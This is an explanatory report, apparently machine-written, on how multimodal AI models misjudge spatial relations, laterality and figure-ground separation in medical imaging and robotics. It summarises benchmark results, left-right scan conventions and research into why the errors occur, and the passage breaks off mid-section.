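# Spatial perception failures of multimodal AI models in medical imaging and robotics: risks and testing before deployment

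## What is spatial perception in a multimodal model, and where is it relied on?

Spatial perception is a multimodal AI model's ability to work out from an image where things are, such as which object is left of another, which side of a body a shadow falls on, or whether a robot's arm has room to pass a table edge. A multimodal model takes images as well as text. The most common type, the vision-language model, answers in text. A vision-language-action model outputs robot movements, with or without text.

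Multimodal models can describe an image fluently and still misplace its contents. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) reports that four older models, including GPT-4o, did no better than guessing when asked how two organs were positioned relative to each other in CT slices. Radiologists and roboticists have begun to use multimodal models for work that depends heavily on position. A radiology report, for example, is wrong if it names the right disease but places it on the wrong side of the body.

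### How a model handles an image

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides the process into encoding, reasoning and decoding. The software first cuts the image into small square patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, for example, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then mixes information between the vectors so that each one also includes information about the patch's surroundings. Each vector still corresponds to a place in the image, as *ConvCue* (2026) notes, although a later stage may merge several into one.

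A small network called a projector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the set-up of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) the language model has had training on text alone, and it processes the converted patches, together with the question, exactly as if they were words. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If Z stands for the converted patches and q for the question, the probability of an answer t₁, …, tₙ is

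p(t₁, …, tₙ | Z, q) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, Z, q).

No step in this chain measures a distance or an angle. Any information about position in the answer has to come from the order of the patches and the encoder's vectors. The formula also shows that each new word depends on the previous words as well as the image. According to Page (2026), in *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports*, this leads the model to rely more on its own text as a draft report grows, so it may report fluid in the lungs because it has already mentioned an enlarged heart.

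Developers build a vision-language-action model by further training a vision-language model to output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, name RT-2 as the first such model and write the general form as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The input at time t, oₜ, consists of camera images, an instruction in words and usually the robot's own joint and gripper state. The output, Aₜ, is a "chunk" of future actions. RT-2 output its actions as text tokens, while many later models have a separate component that generates smooth motion directly.

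Chunks typically hold 10 to 50 actions, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), and the robot carries them out before the model processes new images. One widely used model, π₀, runs once every half second. Between runs, the robot acts on an outdated view, which matters little in an empty workspace but more when a person is in it. When a model answers in text, a reader can check its spatial claims against the image, but a vision-language-action model's errors appear as motion unless the designers have added a readable intermediate step, such as a predicted path for the gripper.

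### Terms

A spatial relation is how one thing is positioned relative to another, such as left of, above, behind, inside or touching. A surgeon wants to know whether a tumour touches a blood vessel. A robot reaching for a cup must determine whether the cup is in front of a bottle or behind it.

Left, right, front and back have meaning only relative to a viewpoint, called the reference frame. A scan has two frames, the image's and the patient's. When a person faces a robot, the person's left is on the robot's right, so "the box on the left" is ambiguous unless it is clear whose left is meant. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) recorded each simulated encounter from the robot's arm, the person's head and two outside cameras, and added an overhead map. The same obstacle can be on the left in one view and on the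 right in another.

Laterality is a narrower concept, meaning the side of the patient's body on which a structure or finding lies, as with a fracture of the left wrist. It seldom comes up in robotics unless a robot touches patients. United Imaging Intelligence (2026) showed a humanoid robot performing an ultrasound examination at a trade fair. Such a robot, when asked to scan the right kidney, has to put the probe on the patient's right flank.

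Figure-ground discrimination means separating an object from its background, even when the object is partly hidden, low in contrast or surrounded by clutter. This is hard in chest X-rays because they flatten ribs, heart, vessels and any tubes into one overlapping picture. *SPARC-Rad* (Tripathi, Seker and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking a catheter (a tube inside the body) for an EKG lead (a wire on the skin) as a typical error of radiology models. A robot would face the same difficulty with a grey cable on a grey floor or a hand half hidden behind a crate.

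A model is brittle if it is correct on usual inputs but fails after a change that should either leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. For example, mirroring a CT slice reverses which organ is on the left of the picture, but a brittle model repeats its old answer. In robotics, Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail once the scene changes slightly. With scans, one suspected cause is the anatomical prior, which is what a model has learned about where organs usually lie and can let it answer without using the image. An image swap test checks for this by replacing the image while keeping the question fixed, to see whether the answer changes to match.

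A confident error is a wrong answer with no sign of doubt in its wording or stated probability. A draft report may place a drain in the right side of the chest, without hedging, when it is in the left. A robot monitor may return the label "safe" while the arm is pressing against a cabinet. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time on answers with a stated confidence of 90% is poorly calibrated. Accuracy also needs to be compared with chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test and 33% with three equally common labels.

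The cabinet example also illustrates collision grounding, a term from Wang and colleagues for inferring from images whether the robot's own body is clear of, touching or about to touch something. The model has to recognise the person and the cabinet and also relate them to the size and position of the robot, which the robot's own cameras may show only in part. The last term, automation bias, refers to people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have overruled it. Aidoc (2026), which is developing software that drafts X-ray reports, names it as a known risk of such tools.

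### Left and right on a scan

UCSF Radiology's *How to Read Images* explains that radiologists view CT and MRI slices as if looking up from the patient's feet, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. The same is true of a frontal chest X-ray, which is displayed as if the patient were facing the viewer. The liver, which lies mostly on the patient's right, therefore appears on the left of the image.

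This makes a simple question like "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" easy to get wrong. The table shows how to answer it for three abdominal slices. Situs inversus is a rare condition in which the organs are mirror-reversed.

| Slice | Side of the picture showing the liver | Answer in the image's frame | Answer in the patient's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual anatomy, standard display | Left | No | Yes |
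| Usual anatomy, mirrored display | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Situs inversus, standard display | Right | Yes | No |

A model that answered from its anatomical prior alone would say "yes" every time. In the patient's frame, that answer is correct for nearly everyone but wrong for a patient with reversed organs. Wolf and colleagues scored answers in the image's frame and randomly flipped and rotated the slices, so a model could not score well by relying on the prior or the convention. A left-right accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which frame the testers used.

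The second and third slices look alike, because a mirrored image of an ordinary abdomen shows the same arrangement as a true image of a reversed one. Applied Radiology's *Knowing right from left on X-rays* gives the example of a foot, which looks like a left foot from one side of the film and a right foot from the other. Telling them apart requires information from outside the anatomy, which on X-rays is a marker reading "right" or "left". Best practice is to place a physical marker in the beam before the exposure, but digital systems let staff add one afterwards, and *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* cites earlier evidence that this increased the number of wrong or missing markers.

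DICOM's *Explanation of Patient Orientation* describes the fields that record a patient's orientation in DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Ordinary picture files, such as the PNG slices that Wolf and colleagues gave their models, do not have these fields, so a model that receives only the picture has to assume a convention. Some scanners and settings store brain scans in the "neurological" convention, with the patient's left on the left, which is the opposite of the radiological convention. *Pipeline for Analyzing Lesions After Stroke (PALS)* describes inconsistent orientation within a single dataset as a common and serious problem.

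### Three kinds of system

General-purpose multimodal models, such as GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, accept any image and any question. Medically trained models, such as MedGemma, have additional training on medical images and text. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is a similarly specialized model for robotics, trained for spatial and physical reasoning.

Single-task tools differ from multimodal models. TotalSegmentator, an organ segmenter, outlines 117 anatomical structures on a CT scan. It cannot hold a conversation, but its outlines have coordinates, which Wolf and colleagues used to compute the correct answers to the questions that the multimodal models failed. A laser safety scanner beside a robot has an even narrower task. It measures the distance to whatever enters a fixed zone and triggers a slowdown or stop, without identifying it as a person or a pallet. The robot safety standards that Wang and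 colleagues cite, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, cover safeguards of this type: speed and force limits, separation monitoring, and protective stops.

The term "radiology AI" covers different kinds of system, and evidence about one kind is of little use for judging another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three tools that a2z Radiology AI (2026) sells in the United States to flag suspected findings on abdominal CT so that urgent scans move up the queue. The company's a2z-Drafter, which helps write reports, does not have FDA clearance. The type of model a product is derived from is also an unreliable basis for sorting. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) covers cleared software that derives from a foundation model, a large network with broad training, but detects and localises abnormalities on chest X-rays. It is better to sort systems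 by what they output and how people use that output.

### Where multimodal models are in use

Report drafting in radiology has gone furthest. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that South Korea approved M4CXR, which writes preliminary chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 medical device in June 2026. Herald Business' *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”* says the model was trained on more than 10 million chest X-rays and reports and produces a draft in 2.3 seconds. In the European Union, a2z-Drafter obtained certification in November 2026 for CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It detects 182 findings and outputs them as a structured list, which a2z Radiology AI says a hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text, so it is partway between a detector and a model that writes reports. In the United States, HOPPR (2026) sells software that places drafts in radiologists'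 existing templates and works with any vision-language model a practice chooses, including open-source ones, so the spatial ability of the underlying model cannot be judged from the product's name.

The largest volume comes from a trial of experimental vision-language models from Cognita, a subsidiary laboratory of Mosaic Clinical Technologies. The company's *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* says the models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by October 22, 2026, at more than 37,000 a day, under a research protocol in which radiologists review, edit and sign each draft. The 100,000 daily exams pass through different, commercial software that arranges what a radiologist dictates. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* presents the experimental work as support for a future FDA authorisation.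 These are the company's own numbers, but even a much smaller count would mean that the research involves real patients on a large scale.

Cognita's chest X-ray model, Aidoc's First Read, and the software described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) all have the FDA's Breakthrough designation. That status speeds up the agency's review but does not authorize their sale.

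An approved device may also still not be widely used. South Korea had approved 549 AI medical devices of all kinds by mid-2026, but national health insurance covered only 49 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's medical AI advances, but clinical adoption remains slow* (2026). The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology has also been cautious. Its position statement, *Artificial intelligence driven drafting of chest x ray reports*, describes the accuracy, reliability and clinical usefulness of AI tools that draft these reports as uncertain. The statement is based on a survey of twenty radiologists who had tried one such tool on 60 cases.

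There is much less evidence of routine use in clinical decision support, where a model would help to choose a test or treatment. Tripathi and colleagues list it among the tasks for which researchers are evaluating vision-language models. United Imaging Intelligence demonstrated an "agent" for treatment planning and patient care at the same trade fair as its ultrasound robot, but a trade-fair demonstration is weak evidence of use in hospitals.

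In robotics, multimodal models serve as planners, which issue instructions for another component to carry out, and as controllers. Among the planners, Hi Robot turns a user's open-ended requests and live corrections into short verbal subtasks for a π₀ controller, and NaVILA, described in *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), generates movement commands in words for a separate walking policy. As controllers, vision-language-action models have folded laundry, made espresso, assembled boxes and cleaned homes absent from their training data. Most of the published evidence for this comes from research trials. Kadam and Parsa's survey leaves out systems that companies announced without explaining the method, so it is a poor guide to what is on sale, and commercial use may well be more extensive than it shows.

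Safety monitoring, in which a model watches a robot and warns of contact, is still at the research stage. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on this task, mostly with simulated scenes, and judged none of them close to reliable. Working installations rely on laser scanners, force limits and emergency stops to stop the robot.

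## How well do current models judge position and separate objects from background?

Current multimodal models are much better at naming what is in an image than at judging where it is. On two tests of spatial relations published in 2026, using photographs and images of real rooms, the best models answered 55% and 58% of the questions correctly, while people answered about 87%. When a moving dot pattern surrounded the target, several leading models did no better than guessing. But scores on some older tests have risen much higher, which may mean that the weakness is shrinking or only that the models are getting better at familiar kinds of question.

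### Tests designed for patients

Clinicians who suspect brain damage give patients simple visual tasks, such as comparing the lengths of two lines, and check the results against those of healthy adults. In late 2024, researchers gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 51 visual tests, 29 from clinical test batteries and 22 from experimental psychology. Most of the 1,586 images could not have been in the models' training data, because the researchers generated them or digitised them from test kits that are not available online. Published human scores existed for 24 of the tests, and 60 adults took the other 27 online.

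On 18 of the 50 tests with usable norms, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored more than two standard deviations below the healthy average, which would be a clinically significant deficit in a patient. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 16. The models were slightly better than people, on average, at recognising objects. They did worst, relative to people, when comparing basic features such as length and size, or when shapes overlapped.

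All three models scored below chance on two tests, hidden-contour matching and occluded-shape matching. In a matching test, the model sees a target and picks the most similar of two or three other images. A hidden contour has no clear outline, so the viewer has to find the shape by grouping elements that lie close together or continue one another. An occluded shape is partly covered, so the viewer has to infer the whole from the visible part. Three models would rarely all score below chance on the same two tests by guessing, so they were probably following a misleading cue, perhaps the look of the visible fragments.

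Newer models have since replaced all three, so these counts don't measure current performance. They are still useful because the human norms show that the models failed at tasks healthy adults find easy.

### Finding an object against its background

Ishihara plates, which doctors use to test for colour blindness, show a number made of coloured dots among dots of other colours. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses similar images to test how well models separate a figure from its background. The researchers started with 17,100 black-and-white silhouettes, which included text, numbers, geometric shapes and 134 animals. Their software filled each figure and its background with small dots, polygons, crosses or stars, using a different set of colours for each. It recorded every setting, so the testers could make the figure harder or easier to see in known steps.

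This produced 70,200 camouflaged images. The questions cover nine tasks, such as naming the figure, counting shapes, finding the quadrant with the odd shape and solving a sum written in the dots. Each camouflaged image has a matching clean silhouette, which helps to separate a failure to detect the figure from a failure to recognise it.

Ten people averaged 88.4% across the nine tasks, while GPT-4o, the best model without special training, averaged 20.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.7% on the clean silhouettes but 1.7% when it had to recognise the camouflaged figures. Larger models did not always do better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 2.1%, compared with 6.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

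Training on camouflaged images raised the smaller Qwen model's average score from 6.9% to 61.0%. The testers used 10,800 pairs to teach it to represent a camouflaged figure much as it represents the matching silhouette. Unfamiliarity with this kind of picture therefore explains part of the failure. But the training and test images came from the same generator, and even the trained model identified only about 30% of figures that were rotated or partly covered, while people identified more than 80%. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the newest models would perform.

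*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and makes a cleaner comparison. It uses 600 three-second videos in which a target made of dots moves differently from the dots around it. The target is a string of four characters, a rotating object or a person performing an action. The viewer chooses from six answers, so chance is 16.7%. A second version of the test removes the background dots but keeps the targets, questions and answer options the same.

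| Viewer | With moving background | Target alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.8% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 63.0% |
| People | 99.6% | 100.0% |

The effect was clearest with text. GPT-5.4 read 96.5% of the strings when they appeared alone and 17.0% when they had a background. It could read the characters and choose the right option, so its trouble was in separating the characters from the other dots. For actions, the best of these browser-based scores was only 29.5% even without a background, so the models also had trouble working out what a few moving points represented.

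The models in the table answered through a web browser, which could have put them at a disadvantage. But when the testers gave the models ten frames per second directly, the best score with a background was still only 20.9%. The videos with a background are designed so that no single frame reveals the target, and the viewer has to combine frames over time. The result is therefore strong evidence about video but weaker evidence about still images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a cluttered table.

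### Judging where things are

In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) tested models on spatial relations using photographs from the web and from their own cameras. The scenes contain an average of 21 objects, about 12 of them partly hidden. The 1,400 questions cover 30 task types in six groups: relative position, depth and occlusion, orientation, size and scale, navigation, and 3D geometry. The team tested more than 25 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

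On questions with four answer choices, the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%, and GPT-5-mini scored 54.3%. People scored 87.6%, and random guessing would score 25%. InternVL3.5-72B did best on relative position (66.0%) and worst on size and scale (49.2%).

The testers also asked the same questions without answer options and used another AI model to grade the replies. Its grades matched the majority view of human graders 88% of the time. GPT-5-mini scored highest among the models, at 40.9%, while people scored 64.9%. Wasi and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's spatial ability. That may be right, but people also scored about 23 points lower without answer options, so the models' drop alone does not show that they had been exploiting the options. The gap between people and the best model was smaller with free answers, at 24 points instead of 33.

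The models made a few recurring types of mistakes. They picked the wrong object in a crowded scene, or relied on an object's usual size instead of its size in the image. They also got the front-to-back order wrong, especially with thin or partly hidden objects. Some free-form answers gave fluent explanations that had no basis in the image. The models made more errors when a question combined several cues, such as depth and relative size.

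*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. A model is given a series of photographs of a room and has to work out where things are, or where they would be after a change that it isn't shown. For example, a question might ask whether a lamp would be to the left or right of a chair if the chair were moved. The 3,862 questions use 182 real rooms with detailed 3D scans, so software could calculate the correct answers. At least two people then checked each question.

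Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of 21 models, with 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random answers. It scored about 67% when nothing in the room changed, 69.4% when the whole layout rotated, and 45.3% when a single object moved or disappeared. Tracking a change to one object was therefore much harder for it than rotating the entire room.

Accuracy also varied with the type of relation. Qwen3.7-Plus correctly answered 80.4% of questions about which things would move along with an object, such as a cup resting on a book. It scored 53.0% on direction and 51.4% on distance.

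Its direction scores also depended on the reference frame. It scored 58.4% when directions followed fixed axes in the room, 53.9% when they followed the camera's view, and 48.3% when they followed an object's orientation. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 39.3% in the camera's frame to 16.2% in an object's frame. Finding a patient's left on a scan requires a similar change of viewpoint.

Six models specially trained for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to random answers and below every general-purpose model in the test. Giving the proprietary models the room's 3D layout as text raised their scores by an average of 30.7 points. They could often work out the answer once they had the layout, so much of their difficulty lay in getting it from the photographs.

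### Is the gap closing?

The clearest way to measure progress is to give successive models the same questions. The table does this for several tests, and each row compares models from the same developer. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions on visual skills that children develop early, such as following a line or understanding a 3D structure. MindCube-Tiny tests whether a model can build up a scene from a few views, and ViewSpatial asks where things are from the camera's or a person's point of view. The scores on those two tests come from *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to rotate an object until its outline matches a target.

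| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking: 22.2% | Qwen3.5-27B: 44.6% |
| MindCube-Tiny | Qwen3.5-9B: 49.9% | Qwen3.8-Flash: 78.2% |
| ViewSpatial | Qwen3.5-9B: 45.9% | Qwen3.8-Flash: 57.9% |
| SpaceCast-Bench | Qwen3.5-27B: 39.3% | Qwen3.7-Plus: 55.3% |
| SpaceCast-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.7% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 58.0% |
| SpaceCast-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 36.0% | Claude Sonnet 5: 38.3% |
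| RoTA-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 10% |

The Qwen models improved a great deal, but some rows compare models of different sizes, which may explain part of the gain. Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet, which are closer comparisons, gained only one or two points. The fall on RoTA-Bench could be due to chance, because that test has only 100 tasks.

BabyVision has the longest series of scores. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists early scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On counting 3D blocks, the best model scored 20.5%, while people got every question right. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* lists a later score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, about twice GPT-5.2's. But LLM Stats compiles reported results, so test conditions may differ, such as whether a model could use software to enlarge parts of an image.

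#### The case that the weakness is disappearing

The newest models do very well on some once-difficult tests. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 84.2% on MindCube-Tiny, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.9%, and Tencent's Hy4 scored 90.6%. On spatial questions from BLINK, a visual test from 2024, the three scored between 83% and 91%. Wasi and colleagues list GPT-4o's 59.0% as the best earlier result on BLINK's spatial questions. The two sets of questions may not be identical, but a difference of at least 24 points still suggests real improvement.

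Model size appears to have contributed to accuracy. On SpatiaLab, the InternVL3.5 family rose from 31.6% with 1 billion parameters to 54.9% with 72 billion. Models with built-in reasoning, which work through a problem at length before answering, also tended to beat similar models without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.3% without reasoning and 52.9% with it. But telling a model to think step by step often lowered accuracy on SpatiaLab, and on SpaceCast-Bench it helped some models and harmed others.

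Giving models image tools can also help. Fu and colleagues tested an agent that let the small Qwen3.5-4B model use other software to reconstruct a scene in 3D and pick out its objects. The agent scored 57.0% on MindCube-Tiny, about 11 percentage points more than the model alone, but took almost two minutes per question.

The paper's own method, S-Mind, trains the same model to represent the 3D scene internally and rotate it to a new viewpoint. This training raised the model's MindCube-Tiny score to 88.0%. Scores also rose by about 10 points on BLINK and 13 on ViewSpatial, neither of which supplied training questions. If other groups confirm these results, they would be good evidence that training can produce a more general spatial ability.

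#### The case that gains do not carry over

Ordinary training gives a less encouraging result. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on worked answers to spatial questions, its score rose by 26 points on MindCube-Tiny and 19 on SPAR-Bench, which are both related to the training data, but by only three points on ViewSpatial and half a point on BLINK.

They also tested what the model had learned by using a small decoder to read 3D positions from its internal state. Of the points that required the model to combine different views, the decoder recovered 11.2% before the model's training and 14.2% afterwards. The large gain in correct answers therefore came with little change in how well the model's internal state represented the scene.

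Li and colleagues similarly found that training on questions like those in SpaceCast-Bench raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on that test from 34.0% to 65.7%, but raised its average on six other spatial tests only from 33.5% to 38.1%. On SpatiaLab, extra training raised a model's multiple-choice score by 11 points but its free-answer score by only one.

RoTA-Bench is useful here because its format is new. The developers turned flat icons into unfamiliar 3D objects, so that a model could not rely on recognising them. At each step the model sees the target outline, the object's current outline and a shaded view that gives some sense of depth. It then chooses an axis, a direction and an angle of 1, 5, 10 or 30 degrees, and sees the result. If A is the set of pixels in the current outline and B the set in the target, the test measures the match as

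IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The model succeeds if this reaches 0.90 within 48 decisions.

Twenty students completed all 400 of their attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 10%, and Claude Opus 5 on none. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a useful direction of rotation 58.8% of the time, slightly better than random moves (53.8%) and far below the students (83.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol had seen about 80% of each object's surface, close to the students' 83%, so its failures were not simply due to too little exploration. Claude Opus 5 had seen only 62%, which may partly explain its failure.

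A low score on RoTA-Bench can reflect poor planning as well as poor perception, because the task requires planning over many steps. A program that always chose the rotation with the best immediate overlap solved only 39% of the tasks. Ma and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept a temporarily worse overlap to bring the object closer to the right position.

Researchers also have more reason to publish a new test if current models fail it, so low scores on new tests are likely even while models improve. Comparing one model's scores across tests is therefore more informative than looking at the average score on new tests. GPT-6 Astra answered 98.5% of MindCube-Tiny's rotation questions correctly, but only 53.2% of ViewSpatial's questions from the camera's viewpoint, and it solved one in ten of the RoTA-Bench tasks. Models have improved on familiar tests, but a high score on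 one spatial test is still a poor guide to the same model's performance on another.

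## Why do these errors occur, and why are they stated with confidence?

Many spatial errors probably arise after the vision encoder processes the image. In several experiments, researchers could read the correct spatial information from a model's internal state even though the model answered wrongly. Instead, the model often gave the usual answer for such images. It can state this answer confidently because ordinary training teaches a model how people word their answers but does not tie that wording to how well the image supports the answer.

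The errors have five main explanations. The image encoder may lose information about position, the language model may fail to use that information, training captions may rarely mention position, learned expectations may override the image, or a flat image may contain too little information about depth. More than one can be true, and the evidence differs by task.

### Does the encoder lose position?

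Many multimodal models use an encoder trained like CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. The caption "a dog and a ball" fits a photograph and its mirror image equally well, so this training does little to teach the encoder to distinguish them. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such encoders favour overall meaning over local structure, and that connecting them to a language model degrades spatial information further.

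In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this by rebuilding LLaVA, an open model, with different encoders and with extra information about rows and columns. The changes affected its spatial scores but did not fully resolve the errors, so the choice of encoder matters but is unlikely to be the whole cause.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, looked inside three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. The encoder in each model attaches a position code to every patch, which records its row and column. The researchers left every pixel in place and reversed only the column numbers, so that in a grid W columns wide, column w became

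w′ = W − 1 − w.

If a model takes left and right from the encoder's column code, reversing that code should make it answer as if the picture were mirrored. The three models did so on 84% to 93% of left-right questions. When the researchers instead reversed the language model's own position numbers, at most 2.8% of answers changed among questions the model had answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored image. Without the encoder's column code, accuracy fell to near chance.

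The 84% to 93% range overstates the effect. With only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer looks like a successful mirroring. Random rearrangements of the columns flipped 17% to 44% of answers even when they kept the two objects in the same order. But rearrangements that reversed the order flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more, so the code appears to supply direction. In these models, the encoder passes on left-right information, and the language model depends on it.

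In *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, Akash and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on medical scans. Their test, SPAR-Bench, is unrelated to the general spatial test of the same name that Fu and colleagues used. Its eight tasks are built from abdominal CT scans with organ outlines, so software could calculate the correct answers.

The team tried 13 set-ups. Five used general-purpose networks trained on the tasks, and eight used one of three medical encoders: RadDINO, BiomedCLIP or SAM-Med2D. In six of those eight, the team froze the encoder, keeping its weights fixed while a small "readout" network learned to extract answers from its output. In the other two, they trained the readout network and also fine-tuned RadDINO. They then tested all 13 on a second CT dataset without further training, and put the same questions to four older multimodal models, including MedGemma-4B.

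| Task | Chance | Encoders, original dataset | Encoders, second dataset | Multimodal models, original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is organ A left or right of organ B? | 50% | 67–100% | 49–70% | 50% |
| Which way round is the slice? | 20% | 44–94% | 8–22% | 9–20% |
| Which kidney is larger, if either? | 33% | 26–36% | 27–35% | 21–51% |

The left-right task included each slice in both normal and mirrored form, so guessing from the usual layout alone would score 50%. Most encoders scored above 95% on the original dataset. The readout must have detected at least whether a slice was mirrored, so these encoders had kept that information.

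Another task shows how a tester could easily miss spatial information that an encoder retains. The team cut out up to 16 organs, shuffled them and asked for their original arrangement. With frozen BiomedCLIP, a readout that received a single summary of each picture got 0.7% of the arrangements completely right, while one that received the vectors for all the patches got 67.8% right. Similarly, *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that frozen encoders retain information about spatial direction that the usual way of scoring them misses.

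The kidney comparison is better evidence that the encoder loses information, because no set-up clearly beat chance with or without fine-tuning. But a single slice can cut the two kidneys at different levels, and Akash and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the "correct" answers unreliable. It is also possible that a different readout would have succeeded.

The researchers interpret the fall on the second dataset as a sign that the encoders had learned where organs usually lie instead of measuring positions in the image. This is plausible but not well established. Their paper reports that performance on distance and organ size held up, but its detailed results show the encoder with the best average falling from 87% to 48% on distance and from 82% to 38% on size. If every skill fell together, the cause could be a general mismatch between the datasets. Several encoders scored only about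 9% on orientation, well below chance, which might mean that the second dataset stored its slices in a different orientation.

### Does the language model fail to use what it receives?

The four multimodal models in SPAR-Bench scored about 50% on left and right. Two of them, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, scored exactly 50.0% in all three runs, as a model would if it always gave the same answer. Akash and colleagues say their design cannot show which part of a model fails. Separate encoders did well, but this doesn't show that the language models cause the errors, because only the separate encoders had readouts trained on the questions, and the encoders inside the four models were not tested.

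*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test that shows objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides and asks for the number of blocks of each colour. People got every count right for 93.3% of objects, and the best of 16 models did so for 7.2%.

Qwen3.5-27B, one of the open models in the test, scored 3.0%. The researchers then trained a probe, a small network that reads information from inside a model, on the image data entering the language model. The probe recovered every count for 65.0% of objects. Training the language model on 800 examples, while leaving the encoder unchanged, raised the model's score to 68.6%. The information had therefore reached the language model, which had not learned to use it.

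Even after training, the model used the information inconsistently. It correctly identified the most common colours 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when it received its own counts as text. Models also did much better on SpaceCast-Bench when they had a room's layout in words. But the colour task involves counting, so its result is only indirect evidence about left and right.

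A probe can also mislead, because it shows that information is present but not where it came from or whether the model uses it. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) found that a probe inside the language model could distinguish up from down with 94% accuracy and left from right with 85%. But according to Cui and colleagues' summary, when testers replaced the images with blank ones, they found that up-down answers relied largely on learned expectations, while left-right answers depended on the image in all the capable models. The probe was therefore more accurate on the relation whose answers depended less on the image.

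A more convincing test is to change the model's internal information and see whether its answer changes accordingly. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models attach an object's location to the word for that object as a "spatial ID", and that editing these IDs can flip a left-right answer. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that object positions become readable in a model's middle layers and the relation between objects only later. The relation was sometimes right even when the model had located the objects poorly, so a rough layout may be enough to determine it.

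Cui and colleagues' analysis of the remaining errors gives a clue to what goes wrong at the later stage. In most of them, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. For example, it might answer "left" both when asked where the cup is relative to the plate and when asked where the plate is relative to the cup. The model may have failed to connect the relation to the right object, or it may have ignored the second object and answered from the first object's position in the image. It may also have failed to locate the objects.

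### Captions and learned expectations

If captions rarely mention left, right, in front or behind, a model has few examples from which to learn how those words relate to what an image shows. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that in CLIP's representations of captions, spatial relations were much harder to recover at every layer than information about the words themselves. But this could be due to CLIP's training method as much as to a shortage of spatial captions, and Alam and colleagues argue that the failure is "not merely a data problem".

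The explanation that training captions lack spatial detail is also less convincing for radiology, where reports routinely name the side of a finding. Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that ordinary training on spatial questions mainly improved answers to similar questions. If missing examples were the only problem, adding them should have helped more broadly.

A related problem is that even when the training text does state a position, the model may be able to predict it without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) analyses this mathematically. Let V be the image, Q the question and A the answer. Training minimises a loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The most that a model can reduce its average loss by using the image is

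I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The first term is the uncertainty given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty given the image as well.

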